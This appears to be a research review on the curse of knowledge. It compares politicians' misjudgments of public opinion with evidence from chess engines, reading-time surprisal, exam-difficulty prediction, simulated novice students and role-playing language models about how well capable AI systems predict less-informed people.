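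Unlike the politicians, these elites showed no overall conservative bias. Democrats and Republicans leaned slightly in opposite directions. Furnas suggested that the difference arises because elected officials hear from callers and visitors who tend to be older and better off, while most unelected elites get no such calls or visits. He also admitted that the choice of issues could be responsible, since Democrats favour most of the ten policies.

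Projection can't explain why left-wing politicians overestimate conservatism, because it should make them underestimate it. The order in which the Canadian politicians placed their tokens suggests a second bias. They began with constituents close to their own position, but as they went on, their own views influenced them less and they added too many conservatives. Dias and colleagues conclude that projection and the tendency to overestimate conservatism roughly cancel out for politicians on the left and add up for those on the right.

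### Whether knowledge causes the errors

None of these surveys randomly assigned people to become experts, as Hinds did in one of her telephone experiments. They can show that experts are often wrong, but not whether expertise causes the errors.

Experience doesn't seem to make politicians worse at judging public opinion. Sitting legislators should know more about their districts and about policy than people running for the first time, so if that knowledge widened the error much, they should have done noticeably worse. In 2014 their average errors were slightly smaller than those of all respondents together on six of the seven policies and about the same on abortion, though they were still off by 32 points on background checks.

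Ordinary people make large errors too. In a national survey after the 2020 presidential election, 89% of Americans supported a peaceful transfer of power, but the average guess was 67%. Respondents also tended to assume that others shared their view, as the elites did. Furnas said that he and LaPira hadn't asked the public to guess. He thought elites would probably do better than the public, but said educated people may also be better at finding arguments for what they already believe.

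Both groups may be hedging, since a person who isn't sure of a figure tends to guess closer to 50%. This would make the most one-sided opinions look less one-sided than they are. It could explain why American politicians in 2012 thought that 32% of their constituents wanted to abolish all federal welfare programmes when only about 9% did. But it can't explain why they put support for an assault rifle ban at 39% when it was 57%, because hedging wouldn't move a guess past 50%.

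Foreign policy is the exception, because experts there did worse than the public. Seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024 covered 4,852 American foreign policy leaders and 13,687 other adults. The leaders consistently underestimated public support for an active role abroad and overestimated how much ordinary Americans disagreed with them. In a further experiment, the leaders misjudged public opinion by more than the public did.

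The likely cause is a stereotype. Psychologists have proposed that people project their own views onto those they consider similar and rely on stereotypes about those they consider different. Foreign policy specialists have long believed that ordinary Americans are isolationists, and polls showing otherwise haven't changed their minds. A large gap can therefore do harm in the opposite way to the curse of knowledge, because the well-informed person exaggerates the difference instead of overlooking it. A doctor who does this would explain too much to a patient who already understands, or assume that she couldn't cope with a frank answer.

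Broockman and Skovron favour the explanation that politicians have a conservative bias because the people who contact them are unrepresentative. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. In earlier decades, when neither party's supporters contacted politicians more than the other's, politicians didn't seem to have the same one-sided bias. Evidence from other countries counts against this explanation. Dias and colleagues report that later research failed to support it, and they doubt that conservatives are the more vocal side everywhere the bias appears.

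Wanting to believe that voters agree with them can't fully explain politicians' errors either. Many readily told the researchers that their party's position was unpopular in their district, sometimes when it was actually popular.

### Which causes could affect an AI system

Developers train language models on text that only a minority of people wrote, and may then adjust them using ratings from people who aren't typical users. If patients who post about moles worry more than those who don't, a model could overestimate how worried the average patient is. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily avoid this error, because learning more efficiently from a skewed sample still reproduces the skew. The evidence on language models' estimates of public opinion, later in this report, bears on how large such errors are.

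Projection is less certain. A base model was trained on so many opinions that, by the formula above, no single view should count for much. But after post-training, an assistant might expect users to choose what it would recommend, just as it might expect them to know what it knows. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* warns doctors against asking themselves "What would I do in this situation?" because of the same risk. Researchers can test for projection in a model as Furnas and LaPira did in people, by checking whether its guesses about users correlate with its own stated preferences after controlling for what users actually prefer.

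Stereotypes could also affect a model, since text about lay people includes many of experts' opinions of them. A chatbot that has learned to treat the public as frightened and ignorant may talk down to the woman with the mole. One that overestimates what she knows would need the opposite correction, so developers need to know which way their system errs before they tell it to simplify.

Politicians want to keep their seats, and according to *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, doctors and hospitals are biased toward recommending the operations they perform most often. A chatbot has neither motive of its own, but developers can introduce something similar through what they reward. If they train an assistant on signals that serve the business, such as how long people keep chatting, it may come to overestimate how much conversation users want.

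The problem that Mulley and colleagues describe in hospitals applies most directly to AI systems. A surgeon who misreads a patient like Susan doesn't find out, so he can't improve. Similarly, a user who gets a correct answer to the wrong concern may just close the window, and the developer can't distinguish her from a satisfied user. Mulley and colleagues want the health service to measure preference misdiagnoses and publish the results. For an AI system, that would mean recording the assistant's guess about what the user wanted, then asking her later, when she knows more about her options, whether the guess was right.

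## Chess engines and reading times as tests of superhuman models

Chess engines and language models exist in versions of very different strength, and researchers can check each version's predictions against what people actually did. They can't run a similar test on a doctor, because nobody can make the same doctor more expert and ask her again.

These tests show only whether a system can predict people who are much less capable than it is, not whether it knows what they want. A chess move shows what a player did, but he may have wanted to win, try out a new opening or finish quickly. Reading times don't reveal preferences either, because how long someone looks at a word isn't a choice.

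### Strong engines and human moves

Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions from real games in which a model correctly predicts the player's move. Even an ideal model can't reach 100%. If half the players at some level choose one move in a position and half choose another, no prediction for that position can be right more than half the time.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) measured move matching for nine groups of players on the chess website Lichess, rated from 1100 to 1900. Stronger players have higher ratings, and the site's average is 1525. Each group supplied about 500,000 positions. The researchers excluded opening moves, which people often memorize, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

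The researchers tested two engines that, at full strength, play far better than any human. Stockfish searches ahead through possible moves and judges positions by rules that experts developed. Leela learned by playing against itself. To get weaker versions, the researchers limited how far ahead Stockfish could search and took copies of Leela from earlier in its training. They also built a third family, Maia, from human games. The table shows which group each version predicted best.

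| Version | Group it predicted best | Accuracy on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, rated 1000 on its own scale | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, rated 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, rated 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100 players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1300 players | 1400 | 51.8% |
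| Maia, trained on 1500 players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1700 players | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia, trained on 1900 players | 1900 | 52.9% |

No version of Leela was especially good at predicting the moves of players at a particular level. The version rated 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Limiting Stockfish's search made it easier to beat but didn't make it play more like a weak player. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted the moves of almost all players, including fairly weak ones, better than the limited versions did.

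Leela's best accuracy rose from 26% to 46% as it got stronger, so these results show no decline. People try to play good moves and often succeed, so an engine that finds good moves will match many of theirs without any model of people. But the engines could not distinguish a beginner's likely move from an expert's.

### Changing the training target

Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained it to predict human moves rather than find the best ones. Each version learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play after training on that many games.

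Each Maia was most accurate at predicting players near the level it was trained on. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the Maia trained on 1900 players predicted 1100 players, and this matched the best result for either engine. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes.

Maia differs from Leela not only in its training target but also in that it doesn't search ahead. When the researchers let Maia search, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points, so Leela's lower accuracy may come partly from looking further ahead than people do. But search can't explain why each version of Maia fits a different skill level, since the versions differ only in whose games they learned from.

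Some search helps a model imitate experts. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called ALLIE on 91 million human games, including how long players thought and when they resigned. Search improved its predictions of players rated 2300 or above, who presumably look further ahead. ALLIE also played 7,483 games against people. Without search, it was too weak to imitate opponents rated 2500, playing about 360 rating points below them. When it searched more in positions where a person would think longer, its strength was within 49 points of its opponents' on average.

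Later models have improved on Maia. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several of them on the same 884,049 positions. (Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts during training.)

| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2, one model for all ratings | 23 million | 52.0% |
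| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| ALLIE, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Larger versions of Maia-3 predict people better, though making the network 16 times larger added less than two points. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on Leela's games against itself. This second network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". Because the two networks were separate, this shows only that one design can serve both goals.

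Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, came closer to using one network both to play well and to predict human moves. They froze the weights of a strong Leela network and trained an added branch on human games to steer it towards the moves of players described in a prompt. The resulting model was competitive with models built specially to predict human moves, which suggests that strength itself isn't the obstacle to predicting them.

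A model can represent a danger even while predicting that a beginner will miss it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied Maia-2 on more than a million positions where it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, whichever player rating the model was given. Retraining only the last layer, which turns this activity into a move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

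This resembles how the ideal dermatologist ignores what the dermatoscope shows when predicting a patient's answer. The classifiers show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it when predicting a beginner's move. Still, Maia-2 evidently didn't have to lose its knowledge of chess to predict how beginners play.

### Predicting one player

All these models predict typical players of a given rating. *Matilda* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers gained another 4 to 5 points by retraining Maia on a single player's games, but they needed at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often better than the retrained one.

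*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) introduced Maia4All, which can adapt to a new player from about 20 games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) explains that Maia4All first learns from a pool of prototype players, with around 2,500 games each, and then matches the new player to them. The system can infer much more from a few games once it has learned how players tend to differ.

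Move matching ignores the natural variability of people's choices, according to the same paper. Suppose a player in a certain position chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that assigns the first move a probability of 100% scores as well as one that assigns the two moves their correct probabilities.

Evidence from chess supports the view that engines predicted human moves poorly mostly because of their training target, not their strength. But a chatbot has a harder task than Maia, which is given the player's rating and has learned from millions of moves by similar players. The chatbot isn't told how much dermatology a user knows, for example. And Maia can predict that a player will lose his queen without representing that he wanted to keep it.

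### Surprisal and reading time

Reading is a harder case for this view, because language models do learn from human text, yet their fit to human readers can still get worse. People tend to read predictable words faster. Surprisal measures how unpredictable a word is to a model:

surprisal = −log p(word | context)

For example, if a model gives "banana" a probability of 1/64 after "I purchased a" and "cassowary" a probability of 1/65,536, their surprisals are 6 and 16 bits.

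To test a model, researchers first predict the time people spend on each word from simple facts such as the word's length and position in the sentence. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the predictions improve. A large improvement means that readers slow down on the words to which the model gave a low probability.

In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022) found the reverse in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Their data came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and 10 people who read newspaper editorials while researchers tracked their eye movements. In every family, the fit got steadily worse as the models got larger.

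This is *decline* in the strict sense, and it affects resolution. The statistical method rescales each model's surprisals to fit the reading times, so a large model's fit doesn't suffer if its surprisals are slightly too low for every word. But for some words they are much too low. Oh and Schuler traced most of the misfit to nouns and adjectives, especially names, on which readers spent longer than the larger models' surprisals implied. Rescaling partly corrected this, but it made the predicted times too long for words such as conjunctions.

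The proposed explanation is that larger models memorize more word sequences from their training data, so they can predict rare words that most readers can't. The models were all base models, so post-training can't be the cause.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, then separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of training. They used eight models trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, with copies saved along the way. Most of the models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens. At that point, larger models did no worse than smaller ones, but by the end of training they did consistently worse. Very small models also predicted poorly, so some capability helps. Hinds suspected a similar pattern in people, whose predictions about beginners may be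 best at an intermediate level of skill.

### How solid the reading result is

*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the possibility that the effect arose because large models had already seen the test passages during training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the effect from reading times to brain scans. The evidence is mainly from English, though, and *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, suggests that the pattern may depend on the kind of text. The models that Oh and Schuler tested are also far weaker than today's assistants.

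A language model that fits reading times well may not expect what readers expect. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) shows that one can construct a language model to reproduce any pattern of reading difficulty. Researchers had avoided this problem by assuming that the model closest to the statistics of real text should also fit reading times best, but the paper argues that Oh and Schuler's results refute that assumption.

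In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer an explanation other than memorization. They found that reading times follow very simple statistics, such as how common a word is or how often it follows the word before it. Language models fitted reading times best at about the stage of training when their predictions most resembled these statistics. Michaelov and Levy point out that readers usually move on from a word within a quarter of a second, probably too soon to have used its full context. If so, a large model may fit these quick reactions badly and still predict well what readers would expect if they stopped to think.

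*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) found that the better predictions may still exist inside the larger models. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can convert any layer's activity into a guess at the next word. In one set of reading times, surprisal from fairly early layers improved the fit more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. With each model's best layer, larger models predicted reading times as well as smaller ones or better.

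However, *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that this analysis chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. Later layers did better than early ones in a slower task where readers chose between two possible next words. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three small models with the words people wrote to complete about 3,000 sentences, and the final layer matched people best.

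### Making models less superhuman

The training target may explain the reading results too. A language model learns to predict what a writer wrote next. The writer knew what was coming, but reading times depend on what the reader expects. After "the doctor examined the mole with a", a dermatologist might naturally write "dermatoscope", and a large model might predict it, but a patient reading the sentence would probably slow down at that word. If this is right, even training on text by people of every skill level doesn't fully teach a model how beginners read. These studies can't confirm this explanation, because nobody trained the models on reading times the way researchers trained Maia on moves.

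*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes language models' superhuman prediction to two kinds of memory. The first is memory of training data. A child hears or reads at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while some models train on 15 trillion and retain most of what they learn. Such a model can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers don't know. The second is memory of the text in the model's context, which is too accurate to match a human reader's. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) studied people reading a passage for the second time. When the models had the first reading in their context, they gave high probability to almost every word, and their surprisals no longer predicted reading times at all.

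Oh and Linzen propose training models on about as many words as a person encounters, removing facts that most readers don't know, and making earlier words fade from memory. They also suggest rewarding a model for giving some probability to cities other than Tupelo, as a reader who didn't know the answer might. They cite studies in which giving recent words more weight improved the fit to reading times, though in another study a human-like fading memory made it worse. In other work they cite, some training on biology and physics textbooks helped models predict readers with that expertise, but too much made the predictions worse. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their account preliminary and want experiments that record both what readers know and how long they take to read.

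A model that had lost most of its medical knowledge would give poor advice about moles. Developers could limit such a model to predicting how lay users will read a draft reply, and use a stronger model for the medical advice. Or they could train the stronger model to make these predictions without losing its medical knowledge, much as Maia-2 can represent a threat on the board and still predict that a beginner will overlook it.

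## Tests of whether language models can take a beginner's view

Researchers can also ask an assistant directly how well beginners will do on a task. Exams work well for this because exam makers often know how many real students got each question right. Exam makers also want to know whether assistants can make these predictions, since trying out new questions can take months and thousands of students.

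### Predicting which questions students find hard

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 language models 667 questions from the American medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 maths questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how hard students would find it.

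The researchers scored these estimates with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It measures resolution, not calibration.

The models averaged 0.28. They did best on SAT maths (0.41) and worst on medicine (0.13). The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Questions it answered correctly | Correlation with real difficulty | Correlation after averaging over student personas |
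|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 | 0.47 |

GPT-5 was the best at answering the questions but worse than GPT-4.1 at ranking them by difficulty, and Li and colleagues conclude that greater scale doesn't reliably help. That is true among the strongest models, but the old, weak models ranked difficulty worst, and across the 21 models, exam scores correlate at about 0.9 with difficulty correlations. GPT-5 trailed GPT-4.1 most on SAT maths (0.25 against 0.48) but had the best result of any model on the medical exam (0.36).

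The last column shows results from persona prompting, which means asking a model to answer as a person described in the prompt. Each model repeated its estimates as a weak, an average and a strong student. No single persona reliably helped, but averaging these estimates with the original one raised GPT-5's score from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think the gain came from averaging out random variation, not from GPT-5 seeing the questions as students do. One could check this by asking GPT-5 four times without a persona and averaging the answers. Whichever explanation is right, GPT-5's single estimate understated what it could do, much as the Canadian politicians' first guesses did.

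Combining different models helped less reliably, because the stronger ones tended to agree more with one another than with the students' results. On SAT maths, pooling the best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker ones brought it down again. On the medical exam, adding weaker models lowered the correlation from the start.

The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether teachers would have done better. Li and colleagues cite evidence that experts' ratings of difficulty also agree only weakly with students' results. In a 2024 competition on the same medical questions, the best of 17 teams reached only 0.25 with systems trained for the task.

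### When every question is easy

People who haven't yet learned an answer can use their own difficulty with a question as a clue to how others will do. A model can do this only if it struggles with the same questions as students. To find out, Li and colleagues had the models sit the exams, then treated them as a class of 21 students and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing tests. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that

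probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A test taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The researchers estimated how hard each question is for machines by choosing the difficulty values (β) that best fit the models' right and wrong answers.

They correlated with difficulty for students at 0.13 on the medical exam and between 0.30 and 0.39 on the others. The average correlation, 0.28, is the same as for the average model's explicit estimates, and only the better models' estimates correlated more strongly. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as worse than the explicit estimates.

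The medical exam shows the problem most clearly. At least nine in ten models correctly answered the same 76% of its questions, and this share was still 70% among the third of questions that students found hardest. When nearly every model gets a question right, their success can't show how students will do on it.

As models improve, their own success on a task seems to become a weaker clue to how difficult people find it. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human attempts were correct. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that people always got right and 32% of those they always missed. For GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, the figures were 95% and 73%, so the gap roughly halved.

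Models sometimes find the same problems hard as people do. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard people and three models found individual sudokus, mazes and other puzzles. Difficulty for the models correlated with difficulty for people at 0.59 to 0.72, about as closely as it did between models. These puzzles depend more on working through steps than on recalling facts, which may be why people and models struggle with the same ones.

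Even when the models in the exam study got questions wrong, they barely used their errors as a clue to difficulty. Li and colleagues calculated how often a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. The average was 56%, compared with 50% by chance, and GPT-5 reached 67%.

A model's confidence in the correct answer may be a better guide to how hard a question is for people than whether the model gets it right. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 13 open models answer medical questions and recorded the probability each gave to the correct option. At best, this probability correlated with difficulty for human candidates at 0.33 on the licensing exam and 0.39 on an exam for physician assistants. The correlation between difficulty and whether the model answered correctly was at most 0.27 on either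 exam.

### Better ranking, but too much confidence in students

In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), the same researchers tested more recent models on 201 of the licensing questions and 158 from the physician assistant exam. Each model rated each question's difficulty as a percentile, from 0 (easiest) to 100 (hardest), so accurate ratings should average about 50.

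| Model | Correlation, licensing exam | Correlation, physician assistant exam | Average rating, licensing exam | Average rating, physician assistant exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 55 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.16 | 0.19 | 53 | 47 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.32 | 0.40 | 29 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.42 | 19 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 39 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 25 | 20 |

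The newer models had better resolution than the older ones but generally worse calibration. Claude Opus 5 ranked the questions best, but it rated the average licensing question at the 25th percentile. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports a similar tendency on a large reading and writing test, where more capable models treated most questions as easy.

Xiong and colleagues tried to correct this by showing Claude Opus 5 hundreds of other questions with their real difficulty and having it write a guide to what makes them hard. One passage warns against treating a question as easy just because the fact it tests seems elementary to the model. For example, one question asks which condition rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, and a candidate who hasn't learned this can't easily work it out from the case.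 With the guide, Claude Opus 5's average rating on the licensing exam rose from 25 to 39, but it ranked the questions no better than before. The other four commercial models also used more of the scale, but their rankings got worse.

Asking for comparisons, which don't require the model to know how good the candidates are, worked better. When Xiong and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B which of two questions was harder and built a ranking from thousands of such answers, the model's correlation on another set of licensing questions rose from 0.35 to 0.42.

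Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found the same combination of faults in ten older models, using 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. For most models, the best correlation between estimated and actual difficulty was between 0.3 and 0.4, enough to help sort draft questions. But all ten rated the questions too easy, most by about one point on a scale from 1 to 10 and OpenAI's o3 by about three.

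Much of the error in o3's ratings was a constant shift, so adding a constant cut the root mean squared error from 3.5 points to 1.8 without changing how o3 ranked the questions. However, giving every question the average difficulty would have produced an error of only 1.2, because the corrected ratings still varied far more than their accuracy justified. Pulling them towards the average would help, but their correlation with actual difficulty was 0.3, so even the best such adjustment would bring the error only about 5% below 1.2.

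Telling the models more about the students made little difference. Brant and colleagues named one of seven countries in the prompt, and four models' ratings differed between countries by only about a third of a point. The differences didn't consistently follow the countries' results in international tests.

A rating also depends on how a model interprets the scale, so a low rating may not show that the model overrates students. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) avoided this problem by asking for the probability that a student would get the next step of a chemistry problem right. The study used recordings of ten students thinking aloud as they worked through 630 steps with tutoring software.

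The students got about 36% of the steps right, but GPT-4.1 predicted 69%. When it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback, its prediction rose to 83%. Assuming GPT-4.1 could have done every step itself, these errors correspond to w values of about 0.5 and 0.7. The extra material should have helped it identify which students were struggling, but it also made the solution easier to see, which may have raised the estimate.

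GPT-4.1 was also poor at distinguishing steps that students got right from steps they got wrong. Given one of each, it gave the correct step a higher probability of success only 53% of the time, or 57% with the extra material. The overestimate was smaller when Borchers and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no, with GPT-4.1 predicting success on 42% of steps, or 56% with the extra material.

### Playing the part of a weaker student

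Borchers and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to continue the students' thinking as a novice would. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model produced an orderly account of the whole problem. Its continuations were longer and more coherent than the students' own, especially when it had more context. Borchers and colleagues suggest this is because models learn from polished solutions that leave out hesitation.

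Models are also poor at reproducing a weaker student's wrong answers. In the study by Li and colleagues, asking GPT-5 to answer as a weak student lowered its SAT maths score only from 92% to 91%.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren who had answered questions about short texts. The children got 69% right. Six models, told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may make mistakes, got between 96% and 99%. The more capable of two Gemini models was less realistic than the other.

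The models' few mistakes weren't especially childlike either. When the real children were split into two halves, the halves' success rates correlated at 0.90 across questions, while the models' success rates correlated with the children's at 0.24 to 0.33. Random guessing correlated more closely with the children's results, at 0.41, presumably because the question formats that are easiest to guess are also easier for children.

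Balog and Bakken then limited what the models could see by having each one write down at most four facts from the text and then answer without it. The gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score and the children's fell from 28 points to 3. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose, so the improvement came mainly from having less information.

But the model still didn't make the same mistakes as children, and its correlation with them rose only from 0.29 to 0.30. When it could read the question first and then write down two relevant facts, the correlation rose to 0.45, but its score was again 24 points too high. Children also misremember what they read, whereas the model's notes were accurate.

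Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, told 13 models exactly which misconceptions to adopt, rather than telling them to "answer as a weak student" and leaving them to work out what such a student would get wrong. One misconception is that Python always checks both halves of an "and" condition. If a condition first checks that a list has items and then looks at the first one, a student who believes this expects an error when the list is empty. Python actually stops after the first check, so no error occurs.

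The 60 questions covered 30 such misconceptions. Claude Opus 5 gave the answer implied by the misconception on 97% of the questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 95%. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, did so on 38%, and most of its other answers were correct. The more capable models were therefore better at setting knowledge aside when the prompt specified which knowledge.

Qwen3 30B followed the misconception on 87% of questions, but the version trained for coding did so on only 45%, although both could solve nearly all the questions when answering normally. In its written reasoning, the coding model started from the misconception and then switched to solving the problem. This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that specialized training, rather than ability alone, can make it harder for a model to take a beginner's view.

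Strong models could also infer a student's misconception from a wrong answer. Given only the question and the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol described the misconception correctly in 92% of cases. A model had written these questions so that each misconception led to a particular answer. Real beginners are less consistent, so their misconceptions would be harder to diagnose.

Training on students' answers can help more than any prompt. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning made simulated students substantially more realistic. In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters imitated people taking a test, and its estimates of difficulty had a correlation of 0.85 with the real values. Two older methods reached 0.68 and 0.75 on the same test. A small model can predict people well if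 its developers train it to, as with Maia in chess.

### Characters who know too much

An assistant can also work out a viewpoint correctly and then fail to use it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studied this with characters in games. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that the warehouse has a mirror hidden in it, and a character who doesn't speak the language is close enough to hear them. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model playing the character can read both the Spanish and a record of which languages the character knows. Gemma 4 31B had the character reply that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

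A model might mention a warehouse by luck, so Zhang gave each of the 480 scenes a counterfactual twin. The twin is identical except that the mechanics name a different object and place. The measure is

net use = share of replies naming their own scene's fact − share naming the twin's fact

Lucky guesses are equally likely in both versions, so they cancel out. Net use is 100 percentage points if every reply reveals the hidden fact and 0 if it has no effect on the replies.

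Across 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for English speech marked inaudible in the record.

Zhang also showed the models the same records and asked them, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, yet net use in the correctly answered scenes was still 68 points. For inaudible speech, nine models reached at least 87% accuracy. In one reply, a character denied understanding the speech and then revealed some of its content: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

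The problem also appeared outside conversation. In a second set of scenes, net use was 61 points for actions the character couldn't see and 72 points for private messages sent to someone else. When four of the models chose where a character should search, changing the hidden location shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

Larger models were often worse. Among the Qwen3.5 models, net use for foreign speech rose from 14 points in the smallest to 83 in one with 9 billion parameters. Among the Gemma 4 models, it rose from 13 to 70, then fell to 46 in the largest. The smallest models may have leaked less partly because they were less able to use the foreign sentence.

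The strongest commercial models mostly avoided the problem. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 all stayed at 9 points or below in the main tests, and nearly always passed on the information when the character was allowed to know it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points for foreign speech, but this fell to 3 when it reasoned for longer. The large open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked as much as the small ones, so size alone doesn't explain the commercial models' success.

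Some of this good behaviour depended on the format of the prompt. In one format, Gemma 4 31B never leaked inaudible speech, but a different layout of the scene's record raised its net use of that speech to 62 points. Changing several features of the format at once raised net use from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from under 1 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A developer who tests an assistant with only one format may therefore miss the failure.

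Zhang suggests that the models learned this from fiction, which often tells readers what the characters don't notice. One result supports this explanation: the open models leaked nearly as much when Zhang asked them to act as the scene's author and write the character's line.

Longer reasoning rarely helped the open models. Asking a model to first list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list cut net use by about 65%, but this failed when the model put the secret on the list. The only complete fix was to give the model just what the character could observe. For example, if the character couldn't see what Alex was hiding, the input mentioned only that Alex seemed to put something away. In the second set of scenes, this reduced average net use from 61 points to zero, and characters still reported everything they were allowed to know.

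### Having a user model and failing to use it

The role-playing results resemble disuse. The same models described a viewpoint correctly and then wrote as if they hadn't, although describing it first did improve their writing. Zhang also cites earlier work in which models could say what a story character knew but wrongly predicted what the character would do.

The role-playing study asked models to speak as a character, whereas an assistant speaks to its user. A chatbot that writes "dermoscopy advised" to the woman with the mole still has to consider how the phrase will look to someone who has never seen the word, and it may fail in the same way. The study didn't test this. Its models also had an advantage, because they were given a record of what the character could perceive, while a chatbot has no record of what the woman knows.

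Restricting the input would keep out some of what the chatbot knows and the woman doesn't. Suppose the chatbot has read a specialist's notes and drafted a reply. A separate copy of the model could see only her message and the draft, and predict what she will do next. This copy couldn't assume that she had read the notes. But it would still know what dermoscopy is, because it learned that in training, and shortening the prompt can't remove it. Yeltekin and Bauer's results suggest telling the copy exactly what she doesn't know. The chatbot would first have to find that out, probably by asking her.

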